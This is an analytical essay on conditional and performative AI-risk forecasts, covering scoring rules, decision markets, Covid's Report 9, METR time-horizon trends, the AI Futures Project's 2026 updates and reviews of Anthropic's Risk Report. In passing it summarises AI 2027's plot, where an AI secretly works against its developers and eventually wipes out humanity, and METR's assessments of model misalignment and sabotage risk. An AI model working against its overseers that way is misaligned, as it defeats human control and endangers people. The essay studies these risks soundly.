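Boeken and colleagues prove when this repair is sure to work. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the condition, and no hidden factor may influence both the condition and the outcome. If a causal diagram leaves another path open between forecast and outcome, at least one model that fits the diagram has no correct conditional forecast. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may be hard to justify in practice.

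Publishing a forecast can change the risk it predicts by changing how fast AI develops or which safeguards people adopt. A trend condition excludes the first effect, and a policy condition excludes the second. The 12% forecast of a blackout assumes that AI capability keeps growing at its present rate. Grid operators who read it might take their control systems offline while capability grows exactly as before, so the condition would hold but publishing the forecast would have lowered the risk. The 15% forecast avoids this problem because it assumes no new safeguards, but publishing it could draw investors or rival governments into faster development and so raise the risk with no change in safeguards. A forecaster who expects readers to respond mainly with laws and precautions therefore has more reason to state a policy condition, and one who fears starting a race has more reason to state a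 trend condition. Someone who expects both responses would need a separate figure for each combination of trend and policy.

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong when a hidden factor affects both the policy and the outcome. In the earlier example of an emergency law, catastrophe followed in 25% of the futures with the law, because the government usually passed it when danger was already visible. Suppose a forecaster publishes that 25%, and the alarmed government becomes 80% likely to pass the law whether or not danger is visible. The law is then no longer a sign of danger, and the chance of catastrophe given the law falls to 17.5%. The interventional probability is 17.5% both before and after publication.

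### Scoring a forecast whose condition fails

A conditional forecast can be well defined but impossible to check. Boeken and colleagues distinguish "observational" correctness, which concerns policies that have some chance of being in force once the forecast is out, from "counterfactual" correctness, which concerns policies that have no chance. Only observational correctness can be checked against evidence. Forecasts about a single AI decision are even harder to check, because only one policy will be in force, and only once.

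The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, makes the gap visible. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The blackout forecaster gave a 15% chance without new safeguards, 5% with them and 9% overall:

| What happens | 15% if no new safeguards | 5% if new safeguards | 9% overall |
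|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, no blackout | void | 0.0025 | 0.0081 |
| Safeguards, blackout | void | 0.9025 | 0.8281 |
| No safeguards, no blackout | 0.0225 | void | 0.0081 |
| No safeguards, blackout | 0.7225 | void | 0.8281 |

If the 15% warning persuades people to adopt safeguards, it can't be scored, because its condition was not met. A warning that works can therefore never be confirmed or refuted, and a forecast of 90% would have gone unscored too. Even when the condition does hold, a single score is weak evidence of which forecast was better. After a year with no safeguards and no blackout, a forecaster who had said 1% would score better than one who had said 15%, even if 15% was the better estimate. Only a long series of similar forecasts could separate them, and catastrophes are too rare to provide one.

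Forecasters who want good scores may also have a reason to mislead. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker picks whichever of two options the forecaster rates more likely to succeed. The true chances of success are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports these honestly, the decision-maker picks the better option, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), because an even chance is the hardest to predict. If the forecaster falsely rates the better option at 20%, the decision-maker picks the worse one, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The false forecast doesn't hurt the score because it concerns the option nobody tries.

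The arms race example has the same flaw, even though both of its forecasts are honest. The forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.16 after publishing 20% and 0.09 after publishing 90%, and so does better by starting the race. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) establishes a more extreme possibility, that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration on events it influences and still have the worst possible expected loss. (Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time.)

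*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers AI models as forecasters and proposes a training method that removes this motive. The model repeatedly adjusts its prediction to fit the outcome, treating the outcome as fixed each time. It ends at a forecast that stays correct once published. Which forecast it reaches depends on where it started rather than on which would score best, so the model has no incentive to start a race, though it might still happen to settle on 90%.

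### Why honest incentives need some randomness

Decision markets, the conditional markets that Hanson proposed as policy guides, can be manipulated in the same way. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a project manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader thinks A's chance is 70% but agrees with the market about B. The market pays traders for making its forecasts more accurate, but only for the developer the manager hires.

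If the trader honestly raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also lowers B to 69%, the manager hires A. The trader can then expect to improve the forecast for A by 0.01 on the Brier score, and faces no penalty for the lie about B.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each trader's score by the chance of the option that is chosen. Suppose the manager hires the favourite 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time. The honest trader now has a 5% chance of a reward 20 times as large, which is worth 0.01 on average. The dishonest trader still expects 0.01 from the bet on A but loses 0.0121 on average from the false figure for B, for an average net loss of 0.0021. The division cancels the effect of each option's chance on a trader's average score, so a trader gains nothing by influencing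 the choice.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best strategy unless the decision is random enough to give every option some chance of selection. Their result covers traders who care only about the score for their current prediction. A trader who plans to trade again might still mislead the others first. The incentive to lie is also separate from the selection bias that Hanson and Dynomight debated, since it exists even when the manager's choice reveals nothing new.

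The cost rises as an option's chance of being chosen shrinks, as with the lottery proposed against selection bias, and here the organiser's worst possible loss has no limit. A government would also sometimes have to reject an AI safety law after hearing that it would save lives.

Some schemes avoid the lottery but provide less information. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for a broad class of preferences, a decision-maker can reward a single expert so that the expert earns the most by recommending an option honestly. This may be enough for a minister, but it gives the public no estimate of the risk. Boeken and colleagues suggest paying the forecaster according to how well things turn out, plus an accuracy bonus too small to affect the choice of policy. The bonus still rewards accuracy only for the chosen policy,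 and the scheme assumes that the decision-maker follows the forecast, which legislatures rarely do.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes an approach that seems better suited to AI. Forecasters predict an observable proxy for each option's results, so their scores no longer depend on which option the decision-maker picks. For the blackout, they might predict how often a test team with AI tools breaks into a replica of a grid control room, with and without the proposed safeguards. Engineers could run both tests whatever the government decided. It would remain uncertain how well break-ins at a replica predict a national blackout.

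### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, a famous policy-conditional forecast. They simulated the spread of Covid through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. In the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", they predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, with 81% of both populations catching the virus. The death totals left out any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

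This condition is stricter than a no-policy baseline because it excludes private caution as well as government action. Ferguson and colleagues thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without orders. They used the 510,000 deaths as a reference point for measuring the effect of interventions and never offered it as the likely toll. They also modelled an intermediate policy, in which people with symptoms isolate, their households quarantine and the over-70s keep their distance. This would halve deaths, but peak demand for critical care would still be eight times what hospitals could supply, even with emergency beds. They therefore favoured much stronger measures, which might have to last 18 months or more, until a vaccine arrived.

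Britain tightened its controls the same day. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported that the government's previous plan could have led to 250,000 deaths. The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported that Deborah Birx, the White House task force coordinator, cited the team's finding on household quarantine. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020) credited the report with quickly changing strategy in both countries. The report probably deserves only part of the credit, since Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their modelling had informed policy in the preceding weeks.

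News reports began leaving out parts of the condition almost immediately. The Independent kept nearly all of it, writing that the deaths would follow if governments and individuals did nothing. Axios wrote that 2.2 million Americans could die "if extreme action isn't taken", which left out people's own precautions and the intermediate policy that would have halved the deaths.

Later that month Ferguson said that UK deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000, given the restrictions in force and the planned increase in hospital capacity. This figure and the earlier 510,000 described different futures, but critics claimed that he had "backtracked". The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) found that Ferguson had raised his estimate of how fast the virus spread and saw more evidence for strict distancing. Faster spread would, if anything, have increased the 510,000 estimate.

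The critics also attacked the wrong figure. Britain had imposed restrictions, so the forecast of 510,000 deaths no longer applied. The condition behind the 20,000 forecast did hold, so anyone could check it against the death count. British hospitals recorded their 20,000th Covid death about a month later, while the restrictions were still in force, so the forecast that people had mocked as a retreat turned out to be too optimistic.

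### Is a policy condition an excuse?

A forecast of disaster "unless governments act" can't be proved wrong if it doesn't say which actions would count. If disaster comes, the forecast was right, and if it doesn't, the forecaster can credit government action. Some government will always have done something about AI, even if it only published guidelines. Trend-conditional forecasts have a similar problem when they don't say which trend has to continue, because the forecaster can usually find one that slowed.

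A precise condition makes it much harder to excuse a failed forecast by claiming that it didn't apply. The forecaster could write "if by the end of 2028 no federal law in the United States requires a licence for the largest AI training runs", add a threshold for "largest", and name someone to judge whether the condition held. Supporters and critics would then agree on whether the forecast applied. If the condition failed, they still couldn't tell whether the forecast had been right, and a forecaster could choose a condition that was almost certain to fail.

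Forecasters can reduce this problem by also publishing the probability of the antecedent and the overall risk, since both can be scored whatever happens. The blackout forecaster gave a 40% chance of no new safeguards. If the same forecaster had exaggerated the risk without safeguards to 90% and kept the other figures, the overall risk would have been 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5% = 39%. If no blackout happens, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.15, much worse than the 0.0081 for an overall forecast of 9%. The forecaster could hide the exaggeration by giving inaction only a 5% chance, but would normally get a worse score on the antecedent. The check fails if the forecast is performative and the exaggerated warning itself makes inaction unlikely.

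Readers can also test the assumptions behind a void forecast. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 0.9% of infected people in Britain would die. If 81% of a population of about 65 million were infected, that rate gives roughly 475,000 deaths, close to their total. The uncontrolled epidemic never happened in Britain, but doctors could still measure the fatality rate among people who caught the virus, and a much lower rate would have discredited the forecast of 510,000 deaths. An AI forecaster who publishes the steps behind a figure lets critics make similar checks, such as testing how often AI agents succeed at each stage of an attack.

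Short-range forecasts provide another check. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid forecasting in Germany and Poland that used horizons too short for new government measures to affect the numbers much. In AI, the grading of *AI 2027*'s early predictions serves a similar purpose. A good record over several months gives some reason to trust a forecaster's grasp of the trend, but it is much weaker evidence that the forecaster can predict what a law would do several years later.

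## What published AI forecasts assume about trends and policy

Readers can hold forecasters to their assumptions only if the forecasters state them clearly. The best-known AI forecasters describe the trends they assume in some detail, usually with figures. They say much less about the policies they assume. One prominent group published for more than a year before its members agreed on what they were assuming.

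### METR's time-horizon trend

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizons for AI agents. METR measures these on existing models, so the measurements involve no assumption about the future, but extending the trend does. METR extended it when introducing *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of what might follow if AI speeds up AI research. METR wrote that AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade "if recent trends hold". This is a trend-conditional forecast with no policy condition.

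The blogger foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the chart's slope more than its latest point. If the trend continues, it hardly matters whether today's best model has a time horizon of 12 hours or 16. This is right about measurement error, because at a pace of tenfold a year, AI agents get from 12 hours to 16 in about six weeks. But the advice treats the slope as given, even though policymakers are among the few readers of the chart who can change it.

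The slope is also uncertain. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers by the Government Office for Science, cites METR's time-horizon figures of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold rise in 23 months means horizons doubled about every three months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, as METR first estimated, 4 minutes would have become about 40.

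Newer models make the trend harder to follow. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used another capability index to estimate that Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of around 40 hours, which is longer than the longest task in METR's test (30 hours for a person). By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were warning in their title that capabilities were "getting harder to measure". If nobody can tell whether a trend has continued, a forecast that assumes it may or may not still apply. Trend conditions usually look more precise than policy conditions, but they lose that advantage once models exceed what the test can measure.

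The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, saw a different problem with using time horizons to forecast when AI will fully automate coding. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, therefore added two other trends, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast and that the extra speed (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months. To reach the twentyfold uplift associated with full automation, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028.

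### The update of 10 November 2026

Three months later the same group brought its dates forward sharply, mainly because of one study. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They looked at internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests. The score used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report.

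METR's 95% interval for the estimate is wide, running from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so the speed-up may be smaller on messier work. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

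In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's figures that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). This surprised them because in August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

They then forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks. They reached these views by extending several trends and comparing the dates:

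- **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing which experiments to run. If AI progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty in the inputs.
- **Labour uplift.** Workers report how much AI speeds up their work. Extending those reports exponentially gives mid-2028, although the workers may be overestimating.
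- **Automation levels.** Anthropic published a graph of how much of its research work AI does, and with how much independence. Extending it gives late 2027.
- **Uplift per point of capability.** Each extra point on a general capability index seems to speed up software research by more than the last. Extending that pattern gives December 2027, or July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier.
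- **A toy model by Tom Davidson.** If better software alone can keep progress accelerating, superintelligence follows in about a year, so the superhuman researcher arrives sometime in 2027.
- **The group's own model, filtered.** The forecasters kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those histories is February 2027. It moves later if the histories must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

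The forecast dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Policy assumptions don't explain this range, because the forecasters make the same one throughout. The rough agreement between methods is less reassuring than it looks, because several of them depend on data from Anthropic. If the forecasters had started from METR's 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same calculation would have given an AI speed-up of about 1.3.

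In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has accelerated. But Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and doesn't show that an automated researcher could quickly master every other field, where a shortage of data might hold it back. This objection weakens the 35–65% forecast much more than the forecast of a superhuman researcher. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, the trend depends partly on chips and budgets, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

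### "No substantial deliberate slowdown"

According to the title of the November update, an intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", with no condition attached. The summary gives the forecast of a superhuman researcher in bold, followed by the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" in brackets and ordinary type.

The group had only recently decided to include such a clause. In an appendix to the August update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear whether its dates allowed for government action to slow AI. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite. The group's older dates may therefore not be comparable with each other, because they may rest on different conditions.

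The group said that from August its forecasts would be conditional on things going "as fast as is technically feasible". It considered this more informative than trying to estimate the chance of various slowdowns. This is reasonable, since its expertise is mostly technical and readers can supply their own view of politics. The conditional and overall probabilities can differ a lot. Suppose a reader takes "likely" to mean a 60% chance, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the superhuman researcher beyond 2027. The reader's overall probability of seeing one in 2027 is then 0.75 × 60% = 45%, which is less likely than not. One reader of the August update wished that another group would publish similar updates on governance.

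Each forecaster publishes an "all-things-considered" forecast, which adjusts the model's output for factors the model leaves out, such as data shortages or the automation of chip production. Since August, these forecasts have also assumed that nobody slows development, so despite their name they do not average over possible policy changes.

The August and November conditions also differ. In September, Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Read literally, the August condition had already failed by then, because development was no longer going as fast as it could. The November condition still holds if those slowdowns were not "substantial", but the summary gives no threshold.

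Neither condition specifies which safeguards are in place. Both would still hold if a new law made companies guard their models better without delaying them, or if governments repealed every existing safety law. Although the clause is worded as an assumption about people's choices, it rules out only a choice to break the trend. That is enough to forecast when a capability will arrive, but not to forecast harm, which also depends on how well people prepare.

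Lifland and colleagues made their forecast conditional on something they want to prevent. In their summary, they call for a pause in frontier development, and the group had already published a prescriptive scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. If governments or companies take the advice, nobody will be able to score the forecast for 2027, because its condition will not have been met.

Retellings often omit the condition. 凤凰网 kept it in the body of its report but left it out of the headline, which said a superhuman AI researcher "may" arrive next year. Tadepalli summarises the update as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, omitting both the condition and the 35–65% probability. Some forecasters only imply the condition from the start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as predicting that we are "on pace" for very rapid progress,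 with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. "On pace" suggests a trend but leaves unclear which trend has to continue and what governments are assumed to do in the meantime.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027*, which the same group published in April 2025, treats policy differently. It is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate coding and then AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. They say that their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the story is "not a recommendation or exhortation".

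AI 2027 was written one period at a time, then scrapped and started again. Around 25 tabletop exercises, or wargames, and comments from more than 100 people informed the story. Its assumptions about how people will respond to AI risk are built into the plot, where characters in governments and companies see the danger growing and react to it. This is more informative than a brief statement of the assumptions, but a story can show only one set of reactions at a time. The whole story is also improbable, even if every step is plausible. If each of ten steps had a 70% chance of following from the last, the full sequence would have a chance of about 3%.

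*AI 2027* depicts human-level general AI arriving in 2027, which its forecasters considered the single most likely year. Their median dates were later because they saw a long tail of slower possibilities. Co-author Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

The story splits in late 2027. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and the news leaks. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or to slow down and investigate. In the "race" ending, they keep using it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, they restrict it and build systems they can understand better, and humans stay in control, though Alexander expects that even success would leave power with a small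 group of technology executives and American officials.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome "starting from roughly the same premises". The endings split at the committee's choice, but the writers also decided everything that happened afterwards, including whether the engineers' attempts to make AI safe would work. Comparing the endings therefore doesn't measure how much a slowdown would lower the risk. The story also gives no probability for the committee's choice.

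### What the grading tests

*AI 2027* contains enough figures to check against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later added that data up to July suggested about 75%, and the fuller regrading in August gave 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

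Individual results varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, scores in the story rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace predicted by the model's central path, or 66% of the pace shown in a graph that the forecasters had published with an error.

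The scenario begins in April 2025 and reaches full coding automation 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months, until summer 2027. At 65%, it would take 32 months, until late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned in February that growth in computing power and staff would probably slow, and pushed their own estimate back to mid-2028.

A critic writing at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores, data centre construction and the like, which do not directly measure what AI can do in the real world. AI's contribution to software research, which matters most to the story, was only 17% of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that company revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since moved ahead of the story. The dispute and the November update both show how much the grade depends on the choice of measures. In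 the update, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the story, less than three months after they had graded overall progress as behind it.

These grades all concern the trend, but the story also makes some political predictions for the period before the split. The most important so far was that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's leading AI projects and made computing power a national priority. The AI Futures Project concluded in August that this had probably not happened. That is only one prediction, but it gives some reason to trust the forecasters less on governments than on technology.

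The committee's decision hasn't come up, so the grading can't support either ending. It may never come up in a recognisable form, since it requires a company to catch its own AI working against it and then share the choice with officials. If it does, the committee will choose one option and leave the other ending untested. So even if *AI 2027* has been roughly right so far, that isn't evidence that racing leads to extinction or that slowing down prevents it.

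### Scenarios sorted by the pace of progress

The UK Government Office for Science groups its five AI scenarios for 2030 by whether AI progress slows, continues or "takes off", and gives policy almost no role. Within each trajectory, it varies other factors, such as how widely people use AI, how secure it is and how far countries cooperate. In both scenarios where progress continues, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In "Augmented Growth", allied countries agree on safety standards and people stay involved in most work. In "Transformation Economy", AI displaces a large share of office workers and most of the profits go abroad.

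The office excludes any intervention by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against each future. It states this condition in the executive summary but doesn't specify whether the exclusion covers existing measures or only new ones. Excluding only new measures would give a current-policy baseline, while excluding existing ones as well would give a no-policy baseline.

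Other governments can act in these scenarios, and some of their actions affect the trajectories. In "Open Frontier", progress slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In "Slow Burn", it slows because of limits on computing power, data and current methods. British officials would face AI at a similar level in both scenarios, but only the slowdown in "Open Frontier" could end because a conflict ended.

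Sorting scenarios by the pace of AI progress suits Britain, whose laws can probably do little to change how fast American and Chinese companies advance. An American official using the same scenarios would miss any benefit a law had through changing that pace.

The office gives no probabilities and says that the scenarios are not predictions, so nobody can score their accuracy, but they can still become dated. Even in "Take-Off", the fastest scenario, AI surpasses human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks only from 2029. Five months after the office published it, Lifland and colleagues gave a similar milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If they are roughly right, officials who test their plans against every scenario will not have tested them against this leading group's central expectation.

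The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, allows for AI progress to slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. It assesses evidence for governments and doesn't recommend particular policies. It comes closest to an assumption about how governments will respond when it describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late. This is a reason to doubt that governments will respond in time, but the report doesn't forecast what they will do.

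### A low risk that depends on limited capability

Some assessments of AI risk make the opposite assumption about the trend, implicitly holding capability at the level of the models that exist on a certain date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July. It argues that they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

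On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

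How long METR's judgement holds depends on the reason for it. METR relied mainly on limited capability, so the judgement weakens with every improvement, even if Anthropic changes nothing about safety. At tenfold growth a year, time horizons would have almost doubled between 15 July and the day METR published its review. Anthropic lists a related limitation in its own report, that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale". If METR had relied mainly on safeguards, the risk could have stayed low for as long as Anthropic kept them effective against each new model.

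METR had used similar reasoning before. In October 2025, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded METR, but later tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in key fields. In November, METR again found that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

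A company and an outside evaluator agreed several times that the risk was low, but the reason for their agreement was getting weaker. That reason would probably fail soon if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, as one forecast predicts. Someone who reads only the conclusions may miss this and take the agreement as a stable pattern. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead.

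### The assumptions side by side

| Forecast or assessment | Trend | Policy | Response assumption | Where readers find the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's summary of *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* | Continued growth in what AI agents can do alone | Unstated | Unstated | Trend in the first sentence, policy nowhere |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Growth in coding uplift, revenue and time horizons | Development as fast as is technically feasible | Nobody slows development | Summary and appendix |
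| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent acceleration, extended in several ways | No "substantial deliberate slowdown" | No large slowdown; other responses open | Brackets in the summary, not the headline |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | Rapid progress that speeds up as AI automates research | A different committee decision in each ending | Governments and companies react within the plot | Introduction mentions both endings, without probabilities |
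| Government Office for Science | Three trajectories: slower, continued or much faster | No British intervention | Other governments' reactions vary by scenario | Executive summary |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | None: capability as of July 2026 | Anthropic's existing safeguards, with little weight on them | None | Cut-off date for the models |

Most of these six forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and only the last is mainly a judgement of risk. To estimate harm from the capability forecasts, a reader has to make assumptions about safeguards, which those forecasts don't specify. None of the six gives a separate probability of catastrophe for each combination of trend and policy, which a government would need to compare its options.

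### American policy in autumn 2026

A forecaster trying to add the missing policy condition would have struggled to say what American policy was. In June the Government Office for Science described it as "growth-first" and unregulated. Statements from Washington over ten weeks the following autumn suggested several different policies.

On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where METR's president testified about incidents involving AI agents (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind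 guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Lifland and colleagues published their forecast between the last two remarks. Their condition depends on whether anyone slows development, so its meaning doesn't change with what the president says about it. If the condition had been "present American policy continues", readers might have expected some guardrails on 10 November and hardly any ten days later.

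None of these statements was a law, so a forecaster using a strict current-policy baseline could have kept the same condition all autumn. The statements were still evidence about which laws were likely to pass, so after each one the forecaster could reasonably have revised their estimate of the chance that the condition holds.

Forecasters can't treat even the strict baseline as the worst case, because a new law can remove safeguards as well as add them. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked draft of a federal AI bill from Anthropic. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. A bill of this kind could cancel parts of the laws that California, New York and Illinois already have. A forecaster who assumes "no new federal law" is therefore also assuming that those state laws survive.

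## Which interventions forecasts lead their authors to recommend

One would expect trend-conditional forecasts, which take rapid AI progress as given, to come with advice about preparation and resilience, and policy-conditional forecasts, which treat the pace as a result of decisions, to come with proposals for changing it. Several prominent documents from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. But there are important exceptions, and the forecasters' other beliefs explain the pattern at least as well as the conditions they chose.

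### Preparing for the trend

RAND (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used capability trends and expert surveys to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They thought it would plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or perhaps earlier, and then asked whether Europe was prepared. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" (a long lull in progress) to an intelligence explosion. The centre suggests that policymakers look for policies that would work across the whole range.

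Sarma and colleagues make the case for preparation in more detail in RAND's later review of AGI forecasting. They largely assume that investment and improvement in AI will continue on the current path, perhaps at varying rates. They mention regulation among the things that might interrupt that path, along with technical plateaus, tighter credit and a public backlash, but don't develop such a scenario. They want policymakers to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Defence planners already think this way about a war over Taiwan, since they can plan a response without agreeing on its probability.

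Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence would change a plan. They would revise any plan that relies on long timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects alone, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be close, since Todd's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model is already 40 hours, a full working week. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to what AI can do, and help for workers to changes in the job market. They would continue investment in innovation whatever people believe about timelines. None of their eight recommendations would slow AI development, and five are about improving forecasts and monitoring.

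Yet one of the eight is Sarma and colleagues' call for forecasts conditional on strategic choices, which assumes that policy can alter the trend. They also concede that if AGI is one to four years away, as some leaders of AI companies expect, much of the preparation they describe may come too late. They call this an argument for urgency, but it could equally be an argument for buying time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also recommend resilience, but they do so because they expect AI to change society over decades, which leaves time to notice harms and correct them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that methods may improve quickly, but that organisations take years to rearrange their work around a new technology, as factories did with electricity, and that safety-critical fields take even longer.

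Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean limiting the damage when something goes wrong and improving society's ability to deal with surprises. Their measures include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and helping defenders, such as software developers, use AI against attackers. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few developers, because it is hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. Because people disagree deeply about where AI is heading, they prefer measures that would help whichever view is right. They accept that some of their proposals, such as encouraging competition through open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

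Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience doesn't fit neatly under either the trend or the policy condition, because they doubt that rapid growth in capability would bring rapid effects. If they are right, slowing the trend would achieve little, but resilience would come too late if they are wrong and some harm is sudden and irreversible.

Part of this disagreement is about evidence. In an August interview for Lawfare, host Kevin Frazier cited a finding by Kapoor and others that AI was still poor at proposing original research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that this proved little, since even *AI 2027* hadn't shown AI acquiring that skill before mid-2027.

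### What Plan A recommends and what it predicts

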